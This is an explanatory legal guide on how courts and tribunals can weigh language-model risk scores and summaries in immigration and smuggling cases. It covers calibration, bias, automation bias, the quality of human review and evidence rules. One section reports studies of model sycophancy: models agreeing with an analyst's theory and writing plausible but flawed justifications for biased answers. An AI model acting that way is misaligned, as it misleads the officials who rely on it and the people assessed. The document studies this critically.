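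The starting odds can hide the same error. If the odds are one in ten because one in ten smuggling tips prove true, they already account for the tip. Only information from outside the tip, or a tested way of telling true tips from false ones, should change them.

### What "likely" means

Many assessments express probability with a word instead of a number. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines these words in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts who express a probability to use one of two sets of terms.

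| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a person under investigation who received the flag described above would be "very likely" to be a threat, but for one of the million travellers with the same flag, even "almost no chance" would slightly overstate the probability.

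The directive separates likelihood from confidence, meaning how strong the analyst thinks the basis for the judgment is. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Products should also describe their sources and methods and distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. A score alone does none of this. However, the directive does not apply to "purely law enforcement information", so ICE could argue that it does not cover a tip about smuggling.

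Analysts have not always used these words as the directive defines them. In a survey tabulated in CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts most often put "likely" at 70 per cent, which fits the directive, and "almost certainly" at 90 per cent, which is now "very likely" under the directive. NATO's "likely" runs from 60 to 90 per cent, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, so a judge reading an allied agency's report should ask for its scale.

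Readers also interpret probability words differently from the official definitions. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32 per cent on average when they saw only the words, and by 66 per cent when the number followed in brackets. A link to the official table made little difference. Readers also tend to take the same word as a higher probability when the consequences are more severe, according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). "Likely to commit an attack" may therefore sound more probable than "likely to miss an appointment". The tribunal should ask the agency to put a number beside the word.

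### Whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

When a language model writes "likely", it may mean a different probability from the one the directive assigns or the reader assumes. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn eleven such expressions into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave somewhat higher figures. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 per cent for people. People disagreed about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50 per cent. A judge could therefore read "Luis is a possible smuggler" as a remote suspicion when the model's usage implies about a 50 per cent chance.

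A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements it rates 80 per cent likely are true. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench*. They used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01, so lower averages are better. Guessing at random among the four options with a stated confidence of 25 per cent would average 0.1875.

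Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among Google's newest models at the time. Developers have since released stronger models, but that result shows that a new or cheap version of a well-calibrated model may be poorly calibrated.

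Small models can be much more overconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), their stated confidence on a hard exam averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Overconfidence is also common when models work as agents, carrying out a task in several steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores help rank cases but can't serve as probabilities until someone recalibrates them.

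Recalibrating means comparing past scores with what happened. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for hedging words. They first gave each word the value that people assign to it. These values helped to predict which of a model's answers were correct in seven of eight tests, though often less well than other methods. The predictions improved when they worked out separate values for each model from its own record of right and wrong answers.

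An agency could do the same with a risk score. Suppose 30 per cent of the people who absconded had scored four out of five, as had 15 per cent of those who did not. A four would then have a likelihood ratio of 2. If one person in ten absconds, someone with a four has an 18 per cent chance of doing so, which is lower than most readers would guess from the score.

None of these tests required a model to judge whether a real person was dangerous. Their questions had known answers, whereas agencies often never learn whether a flag was right. A confidence figure beside Luis's name is also ambiguous, because it could mean how likely the model is to have read the tip correctly or how likely he is to be a smuggler.

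### Ratings that change between runs

Rerunning the same model on the same file often gives much the same rating. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), models rated how safely a chatbot had handled suicide risk in its conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, five runs of the same model agreed at 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the model. Four different models agreed at only 0.78. If these figures carry over to police work, switching vendors will change more ratings than rerunning the existing tool.

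Small changes to the text are a more serious problem. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) reports that adding clinically irrelevant details to patients' records made hospitalisation risk scores less stable in all four models tested, and that changing the prompt independently had the same effect. The first irrelevant details added had the largest effect. A tip is full of such details, like the parking quarrel or the bakery downstairs. According to *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), averaging the scores from several rewordings of the same instruction gives steadier results than using one prompt.

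Ratings are much steadier when a clear rule decides the answer. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to immigration cases governed by fixed rules, such as whether someone had applied for asylum within 365 days. The stories changed outcomes by an average of 0.8 percentage points across eight models, and six models' outcomes did not change. No such rule determines whether *mueve gente* ("moves people") describes a crime.

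Rerunning a tool until it raises a flag makes the flag weaker evidence. If each run wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless people and the errors are independent, ten runs will flag about 9.6 per cent of them at least once. The likelihood ratio drops from 90 to about 10, and in the group where one in ten is a threat, a flag is right 54 per cent of the time instead of 91 per cent. Errors on the same file tend to repeat, so the real drop would be smaller. The tribunal should still ask how many runs there were and see all the results.

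Even equally accurate systems can disagree about a person. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that is not a language model and that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Models with about the same overall accuracy gave the same prisoner different ratings, so a rating could depend on which model the developers chose. The study proposes a "lowest-risk policy", which would resolve these disagreements in the prisoner's favor but would miss some prisoners who do reoffend.

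### Models that agree with the analyst

Language models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. If an analyst types, "We think Luis runs a smuggling ring. Assess this tip," the model may return a rating that restates the analyst's theory in more official wording. A tribunal that counts both the analyst's suspicion and the rating would then be counting one opinion twice.

An analyst can influence a model's analysis without stating a theory. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that making the user's goal prominent in the prompt shifted a model's analysis, and that more capable models were more susceptible. Asking the model for its reasons is only a partial safeguard. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning generally reduced sycophancy, but that a model under pressure from a user's opinion or an authority often wrote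 a plausible but flawed justification for the biased answer.

Repeated questioning can make this worse. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that someone who reasons perfectly from evidence chosen to fit a theory grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's tests, unbiased evidence led to the correct answer five times as often as an ordinary chatbot's replies. An analyst who asks ten questions that assume Luis is a smuggler may get ten supporting answers without learning anything new.

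A model may change its rating out of sycophancy or because the user's message contains real evidence. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a model should respond to such evidence. If the analyst adds that a second witness saw money change hands, the rating should rise. To tell the two causes apart, a reviewer can run the tip with a neutral prompt, then with opinions that add no new facts, such as "we think he is a smuggler" and "we think he drives builders to work". If the rating follows the opinion, it provides no evidence beyond that opinion.

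The size of the effect varies widely. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on pairs of invented cases that differed only in an irrelevant feature. Changing the authority behind a claim reversed 5.8 per cent of decisions on average, and rewording the same facts more or less favourably reversed 5.0 per cent. Trivial changes such as punctuation also reversed about 5 per cent, so these averages are close to noise. In cases built from real defendants' records, however, GPT-5.2 reversed 14 per cent of its decisions when the authority changed and 16 per cent when the wording changed. Each test had only 50 pairs, so the true rates could be half or nearly double those.

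### Names, religion and nationality

Older studies listed in *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) found that language models disproportionately associated Islam with violence and terrorism. Those findings do not show whether such associations change a model's ratings. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated emergency calls, which eleven models rated on a five-level scale from "no officer needed" to the most urgent response. One call, for example, was about a man who left a bag at a subway station. In one version he had a Muslim name or wore Islamic dress, and in the other the caller mentioned neither.

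The models gave nearly the same rating to violence in progress whatever the person's religion, sex or race. The average shift was 0.015 of a level, compared with 0.207 in the ambiguous calls. Signs of religion had the largest effect, followed by sex and then race, but the direction varied. In English, the models rated the Muslim man with the abandoned bag 0.385 of a level more urgent on average. They rated a Muslim man standing near a monument less urgent, mainly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered that rating by 1.7 levels in English and 2.0 in Mandarin.

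An average across all calls would hide most of this, because upward and downward shifts cancel out. An audit in one language can also mislead, because the effect of the person's sex was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the effect of race was about twice as large in English. The test did not vary dialect, so an agency that feeds transcripts to a model should also compare the same account in standard and dialect speech.

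Names appear to matter less. In Basu and Chakraborty's invented cases, swapping names and similar markers reversed only 2.2 per cent of decisions on average, less than the noise. On the cases from real records, GPT-5.2 reversed 7.5 per cent. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) tested older GPT models on immigration applicants and found that nationality had little effect on most of the choices. But GPT-4 suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional "security checks", a difference that a court would miss if it looked only at who was accepted.

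This kind of bias makes a flag weaker evidence against some groups than others. Suppose the system flags 90 per cent of smugglers in every group, but also flags 1 per cent of harmless people named in English tips and 4 per cent of those named in Spanish tips. A flag's likelihood ratio is then 90 for English tips and 22.5 for Spanish ones. If one in ten people named in tips in each language is a smuggler, 91 per cent of the people flagged from English tips are smugglers, compared with 71 per cent from Spanish tips. Using an average across both languages would overstate the evidence against Luis.

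### How much weight to give an unexplained score

Many tools produce a score without reasons, and there are good arguments for treating it only as a lead, which an officer may use to decide where to look but may not cite as proof. This works for screening travellers, since officers who read 10,089 files will find 90 of the 100 threats without reading a million. It protects people less if following up a lead means a dawn visit, because 9,999 harmless people would get one. It also works only if the officer finds something new. Learning that strangers arrive at Luis's flat at five in the morning adds nothing if the tip already said so.

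For the 1,000 people under investigation, the same rule would make a tribunal ignore a flag that is right 91 per cent of the time, while perhaps accepting an analyst's untested opinion. Weighting the score in proportion to its measured likelihood ratio avoids this and gives the right answer in both groups. Courts treat the ratios from DNA software in roughly this way.

The ratio is hard to estimate reliably. Suppose testers ran the system on 100 harmless people and it wrongly flagged one. The observed false positive rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as about 5.4 per cent, which would reduce the ratio from 90 to about 17. In the group under investigation, a flag would then be right about 65 per cent of the time. An agency that wants the tribunal to use a ratio of 90 should run a larger test. Until it does, the tribunal should use the lower figure.

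The strictest view is that an unexplained score deserves no weight, partly because nobody can challenge a number that comes without reasons. That objection remains even if the score is very accurate. On the arithmetic alone, giving the score no weight is right when nobody has tested the system and too strict when someone has tested it well. An untested score may be worth something, since models' scores often rank cases sensibly, but a judge can't tell how much. Its likelihood ratio could be 1.2, which would raise a one-in-ten chance to about 12 per cent, or 90, which would raise it to 91 per cent. Guessing the ratio would favour the party that failed to run the test.

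The best rule for a tested system is therefore to give its score proportionate weight, using the cautious end of the measured range. An untested score can prompt an inquiry but should not count as evidence. Luis's category fails for a simpler reason, which is that it comes from a tip the tribunal can read. The agency might show that tips its system labels as smuggling prove true more often than similar tips it labels as something else. That would help the tribunal interpret the woman's message, but she would still be the only witness, and she was repeating what Marta told her.

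## Judge whether the human review was real

Agencies answer most criticism of these tools by pointing out that a person makes the decision. DHS says of ELITE that officers "review and validate the AI-driven outputs before determining actions". If an officer reads the woman's Spanish message and phones Marta, the file contains new evidence, and a tribunal can weigh the officer's conclusion like any other. If the officer only glances at the word "smuggling" and clicks a button, the tribunal still has only the model's interpretation of the tip, under an official's name.

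A signature looks the same whether or not the officer properly reviewed the assessment. A senior officer's approval doesn't help much, since the chief constable of West Midlands Police backed a case whose sources he didn't know. An advocate should ask what the officer had on the screen, how long the officer spent on the case, how often officers in that unit reject the model's output, and what happens to those who do. Most of this information should be in logs and personnel policies.

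### What the officer saw

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Accepting "smuggling" is an error of commission. If an officer never learns that the men at Luis's door carry tools, that is an error of omission, and an officer who sees only the summary cannot avoid it.

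Agencies often reply that the source was one click away. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how people use such links. They asked 308 adults in the United States eight difficult two-answer questions and showed them prepared responses from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the responses were wrong. Each came with an explanation, three working links, both or neither.

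| What came with the wrong answer | Share of participants who agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| Links only | 68% |
| Explanation only | 83% |
| Explanation and links | 77% |

Links helped, but adding a fluent explanation cancelled most of the benefit. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When people did open one, they rejected the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when they did not. Even people who opened a link usually accepted the wrong answer, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so these figures are probably worse than those for routine police work. They also let participants choose whether to open links, so the people who did may have been more careful.

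Citations can also reassure people who don't read them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot anything they liked and received answers with no citations, one or five. Participants checked fewer than 10 per cent of the answers that had citations. "Checking" meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address, so they probably read the cited pages even less often. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the researchers had taken the addresses at random from other people's questions, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

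Both experiments used paid online volunteers in 2024, who lost nothing by being wrong. An officer who has to sign a document may take more care. But a link in Luis's file proves only that the officer could have opened the tip, and the access log can show whether the officer opened it.

Warnings are a weak substitute for human review. Kim and colleagues note that earlier attempts to mark uncertain passages, or to add words such as "I'm not sure", helped readers only in some forms. In their own data, agreement with a wrong answer fell from 83 to 70 per cent when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. That comparison rests on only three responses, but it suggests that a specific cue works better than a general one. A banner reading "AI-generated, verify before use" appears on good and bad summaries alike, whereas printing the words *mueve gente* beside "smuggling" would let a Spanish-speaking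 analyst dispute the translation.

### Time, workload and the order of reading

People check less when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction meant extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. According to research from aviation, medicine and the military summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is heavy, as it is for an officer with 200 tips to clear before lunch.

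Time logs are useful because reading takes a minimum amount of time. Most adults need about an hour to read a 15,000-word interview, so an officer who approved the summary four minutes after opening it did not read the interview. In the Home Office trial, caseworkers saved 23 minutes with the summary tool, which implies that they took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Some of the saving may have come from writing fewer notes, so these figures don't settle whether they read less. But a department that claims its caseworkers still read every transcript in full should be able to explain how they saved the 23 minutes.

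The order of reading matters as well. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. In ICE's tip system, analysts see the bottom line first. Hiding the summary until the analyst had chosen a category would use up much of the time the system saves, so an agency might do it for one tip in 20. That would also show how often analysts disagree with the model when it hasn't influenced them.

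### How often officers overrule the machine

An agency that cannot say what share of outputs its officers changed or rejected has little basis for claiming that they review the outputs. The share is most informative when compared with the tool's measured error rate. Suppose tests show that a tool recommends the wrong category for 8 per cent of tips, and that officers changed 50 of its last 10,000 recommendations. About 800 of the 10,000 were wrong, so officers missed at least about 750 mistakes, even if all 50 changes corrected one.

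If the tool's error rate is unknown and officers rarely change its assessments, the tool may be excellent or the officers may be passive. A watchdog can find out which by planting errors, as testers do to check their graders, with a safeguard to stop anyone acting on them. If officers catch six of 20 planted errors, human review removes roughly 30% of mistakes, and the agency should not call it validation.

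The same test shows how much an officer's approval strengthens a flag. Suppose half of a system's flags are right. If officers approve 99 per cent of the right flags and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and an approved flag is right about 52 per cent of the time. If they still approve 99 per cent of the right flags but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, the ratio is nearly 5 and an approved flag is right about 83 per cent of the time. The tribunal therefore has little reason to give weight to the officers' approval unless they reject most of the wrong flags.

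### Whether the officer could say no

Officers who can see that a lead is poor may still follow it to meet a quota. In the Oregon case on warrantless arrests, an agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. Testimony also described the ELITE app's leads as generally "not accurate". The app marked people with an "immigration nexus", a label that could cover someone who had arrived lawfully and become a citizen.

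In the Woodburn operation, officers watched a man get into a white van, ran the plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. The team later suggested that they had suspected smuggling or trafficking, an explanation Judge Kasubhai called unfounded and pretextual. People made every decision, but on this evidence none of them tested the lead before acting on it.

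Experience affects whether a reviewer can resist a machine's suggestion. Loftus reports that ICE added over 12,000 employees in a hurried recruitment drive while cutting its training curriculum, and quotes a recent recruit saying that ELITE is one of the first applications new officers receive. A recruit with a few weeks in the job has little knowledge with which to question a map.

Judge Kasubhai's injunction, for example, requires the arresting agent to assess each person's risk of escape separately before making a warrantless arrest. The government must also report on these arrests every 30 days and document the circumstances of each, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government appealed in April 2026. The order requires a named person to give a reason that a judge can read, and a pin on a map would not be enough. It doesn't regulate software.

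### When a person and a machine do better together

Automation bias is common but not inevitable. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their normal work. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker effects. An agency can fairly cite this to support a review by an analyst who has handled smuggling tips for ten years, although the number of studies is small.

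*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI on their own. When the AI was stronger, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, presumably because people overruled correct answers. These losses were more common in decision tasks than in writing tasks.

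A tribunal can apply this by asking whether the officer could have done the work without the model. An officer who speaks fluent Spanish and knows how day labourers talk could improve on the model's summary of the woman's tip. An officer who reads only English could correct a wrong date but not the verb, so this officer's approval adds nothing on the most important point.

Published experiments on serving intelligence staff are scarce. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a national-security scenario but tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, and people with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. If analysts behave similarly, an hour's introduction to a tool could make their review worse.

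### European law on scores and human review

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person and are based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

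The judges wanted the woman to be able to get her score explained. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, she could not make SCHUFA explain the score, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Someone whom ICE's Hurricane Score labelled likely to abscond would have faced a similar problem if officers nearly always followed the score.

The ruling bears most directly on civilian bodies such as asylum offices, because police work against crime comes under a separate EU directive with a similar rule and national security is largely outside EU law. It also concerns a score, whereas a summary does not recommend an outcome. An advocate could still argue that a caseworker who reads only the summary draws strongly on it. In the UK, where the ruling does not bind the courts, the test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement"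 in the decision. Under either rule, the share of cases in which officials depart from the machine's output is among the best evidence available of whether the review was real.

The court considered security screening directly in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian challenge to the EU system for checking air passengers' booking records. National units compare these records with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The court let the system stand but interpreted its rules strictly. Staff must review every match individually by non-automated means, under clear rules that help them spot discrimination, and their conclusion takes priority over the program's. According to figures before the court, human review in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five of every six people flagged were false matches, so the reviewers evidently could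 reject the program's results and did.

The court also barred self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention. It reasoned that such programs are opaque, so staff might be unable to work out why one had produced a match, and their review would become pointless. It is debatable whether the ban covers language models. If the agency fixes the model's version, the model does not change between tips, so it may fall outside the wording. But an analyst still can't find out why it chose "smuggling", and that kind of opacity was the court's reason for the ban. A vendor that replaced the model without notice would also be changing the criteria without the agency's approval.

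### ICE's tools and the "principal basis" test

US policy draws a similar line, with less at stake for the agency. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office classes an AI use as "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact tools before use, assess and monitor their effects, train staff, build in fail-safes and offer an appeal, according to FedScoop. Other tools are exempt from these requirements. The memorandum presumes that certain uses, including some in law enforcement, are high-impact, but the agency's own Chief AI Officer can overrule this. According to Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, DHS classed 55 of its 238 uses as high-impact and 134 as not, and removed the presumption from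 the other 49.

ELITE is one of the 49. DHS argues that the language model only extracts and tidies addresses, that officers validate its output, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. That argument is reasonable for this one task. If the model miscopies an address from a warrant, an officer can check it against the warrant, and the address alone is not why ICE wants to deport the person.

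The Oregon testimony is the main evidence on the other side. Officers used ELITE to find areas with many possible targets, which led them to stop people nobody had identified. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues see a conflict between that use and DHS's description. The wording of the memorandum's test also matters, because it covers any output that is "a principal basis" for a decision, and a decision can have more than one. DHS denies in its justification that ELITE is "a principal basis", but then argues that the model is not "a primary basis" and points instead to the "full investigative process". In Woodburn, officers did little investigation between consulting the map and making the stop.

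DHS could answer that ordinary software drew the map and that the memorandum covers only AI. That may be correct. The classification would then be defensible for the model, but ELITE as a whole would still lack the safeguards its use in Oregon called for. Based on the public record, the exemption is hard to justify wherever officers choose a place or a person because of the app.

The tip summariser has a simpler classification, "not high-impact", and its entry in DHS's inventory gives no justification. The best argument for this classification is that analysts do substantial work after the model runs. According to an official notice described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*, tip-line specialists search DHS, law-enforcement and immigration databases before referring leads to other offices. If so, the model affects only the order in which analysts read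 tips, and a person then examines each one.

However, the model's category determines which tips get quick attention, and its summary influences what the specialist looks for in those databases. A search for Luis would probably turn up something, such as Rafael's arrest at the same address. DHS exempted earlier tools on the ground that a human reviewed their output. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticised this because the output could still feed an investigation or prosecution. The classification seems fair if the bottom line stays on the tip line and the referral rests on the woman's own words, but not if the bottom line enters the case file, as it did in Luis's example. A lawyer can test this by checking whether the referral repeats the model's wording.

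Some of the labels have become harder to check. FedScoop reports that when DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, it moved a border agency's identity tool out of the high-impact class without giving a reason and deleted the risk-management entries already filled in. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone can challenge such a determination. But a judge does not need to decide whether the label is right. "Not high-impact" means that the policy did not require the agency to test the tool, and if the agency did not test it, the court has no error rate.

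### What court records show about student visas

Press reports and lawsuits since 2025 have claimed that the US government uses AI to find foreign students whose visas it then revokes. Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression (2025) describes a programme called "Catch and Revoke" that allegedly used AI to identify non-citizens who had spoken in support of Palestinian rights. A May 2026 complaint published by EFF (2026) alleges that the government uses automated technologies and AI to monitor the online speech of visa holders and permanent residents. A lawyer should not cite these allegations as findings.

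The trial before Judge William Young in Boston established a different mechanism. In his opinion, *Deportation Ruling* (2025), Young wrote that there was "but little dispute over the facts". Working Immigrants' *DHS used private sources to identify foreign students* (2025) summarises those facts. Homeland Security Investigations assembled a "Tiger Team" of analysts to work through thousands of names from similar private lists and Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The analysts looked for signs of "support for terrorist organizations" without clear standards, and within days they were writing reports recommending people for visa revocation or deportation. GBH's *Judge finds Trump administration unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over Gaza war protests* (2025) reports that Peter Hatch, an official in the unit, testified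 that he could not recall a student protester being referred for revocation before that year.

Young held that the policy violated the First Amendment, and in January 2026 he set it aside. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the appeals court has suspended the part of his order that would have let members of the plaintiff academic associations quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional* that in August 2026 another federal judge, Noël Wise, also found policies of deporting foreign students for their speech unconstitutional.

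A separate case in Oakland, California, concerns students whose immigration records officials terminated in April 2025. ICE had run their names through the National Crime Information Center, a police database, according to Courthouse News Service's *International students continue to challenge Trump admin* (2026). A name search like this needs no language model and can go wrong for the same reasons as any other name match.

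None of these accounts of the trial or the database search attributes the choice of students to AI, but the same questions about review apply. The Tiger Team's analysts started with names picked by a hostile website, had thousands to review and had no clear standard for rejecting one. A student's lawyer can ask in disclosure whether software helped put the client on a list, but the trial evidence already gives the lawyer strong grounds to challenge how the analysts handled that list.

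## Decide whether a trial court may admit it

Suppose federal prosecutors charge Luis with transporting people who are in the United States unlawfully. They want to show the jury a two-page text that a language model wrote from his file. The text summarises the woman's tip, an officer's note of a phone call with her and three months of Spanish messages from Luis's phone. It ends with the words "pattern consistent with organised human smuggling". The only witness they offer on it is the officer who uploaded the file and printed the result.

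The judge has to apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, none of which mentions language models. Luis's lawyer can object under several of the rules, and the judge can exclude some sentences of the assessment and admit others.

### Relevance and authenticity

Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, so almost everything in an investigator's file is relevant. Luis's lawyer has a better objection under Rule 403, which lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jurors substantially outweighs its value as proof. Jurors can read a translation of Luis's messages themselves, so the last line of the text adds little except an official-sounding conclusion.

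Evidence is authentic if it is what the party offering it claims it is. Rule 901 requires only enough proof for a reasonable jury to accept that claim, so the proof needed depends on what the prosecutors claim. If they claim only that the program printed this text on 4 June, the officer's testimony is enough. If they claim that the program's results are accurate, they can use Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the program and showing that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets them replace the live witness with a certificate from a qualified person.

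A judge shouldn't treat Rule 901(b)(9) or Rule 902(13) as a test of the model. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, has spent three years on this problem. In May its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, reported that a certificate under Rule 902(13) leaves the other side free to object that the information is unreliable (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines that proposal by studying how federal courts applied the rule between January 2020 and April 2026.

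If someone had used AI to fake a screenshot and attached it to the tip, Luis's lawyer would have a separate challenge, to the source document itself. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such cases but has not proposed it. Under the draft, the party alleging a fake would first have to produce evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Such challenges are still rare in federal courts, and only 15 of 931 judges who answered a survey had faced one, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The text about Luis is not a forgery, because the prosecutors admit that a program wrote it.

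### Hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it states is true. Judges exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so federal courts have generally held that what a machine produces by itself is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit admitted a Google Earth image with a marker that the program had placed automatically from coordinates. If a person had placed and labelled the marker, the label would have been hearsay.

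The advisory committee also thinks that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine a program. This is true of the words "pattern consistent with organised human smuggling", which no person wrote. But most of the text about Luis repeats what people said. The claim that he "moves people" went from Marta to the caller, and from the caller to the officer, who typed it before it reached the model. Rule 805 requires an exception for every layer of hearsay, and adding a program at the end doesn't remove the earlier layers.

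Marta's remark and the caller's tip have no obvious exception. In a criminal case, prosecutors can't use the public records exception to admit what police officers observed, so the officer's note doesn't fit easily either. If the officer signs the model's text as a report, the report is also the officer's statement and needs its own exception. Prosecutors may argue that they are offering the tip only to explain why officers began to watch Luis. Judges often accept this argument, but "officers received information" would explain it just as well without the word "smuggling".

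Luis's own messages are different because the hearsay rule does not exclude a defendant's own words when the prosecution offers them against him. Prosecutors still can't use a model's paraphrase to prove what he wrote. Rule 1002 generally requires the original document for that, and jurors would need a translation from a qualified interpreter.

An exception in Rule 1006 allows a party to summarise records too voluminous for the court to examine conveniently, as long as it makes the originals available to the other side. Three months of messages might qualify, but a one-page tip would not. A model could therefore draft a summary, which an analyst would check against every message and defend in the witness box. The jury would be relying on the analyst's checking, and Luis's lawyer could cross-examine the analyst about it.

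The hearsay rule therefore excludes most of the tip in this text without any ruling on AI. It is much less effective at excluding conclusions that a model draws from records no person wrote, such as phone location data.

### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors can't use an absent person's testimonial statement to prove that what it says is true unless the person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. A testimonial statement is, roughly, one whose main purpose is to create evidence for a prosecution. What witnesses tell investigators about past crimes is usually testimonial. A statement barred by this rule is inadmissible even if it fits an exception to the hearsay rule.

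In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the laboratory analyst who tested drugs that police seized from Jason Smith had left her job before the trial. A different analyst testified and gave his own opinion, using her notes and report. The state argued that he mentioned her work only to explain his opinion. The Supreme Court rejected this because her findings supported his opinion only if they were true. It sent the case back for the Arizona court to decide whether her notes were testimonial.

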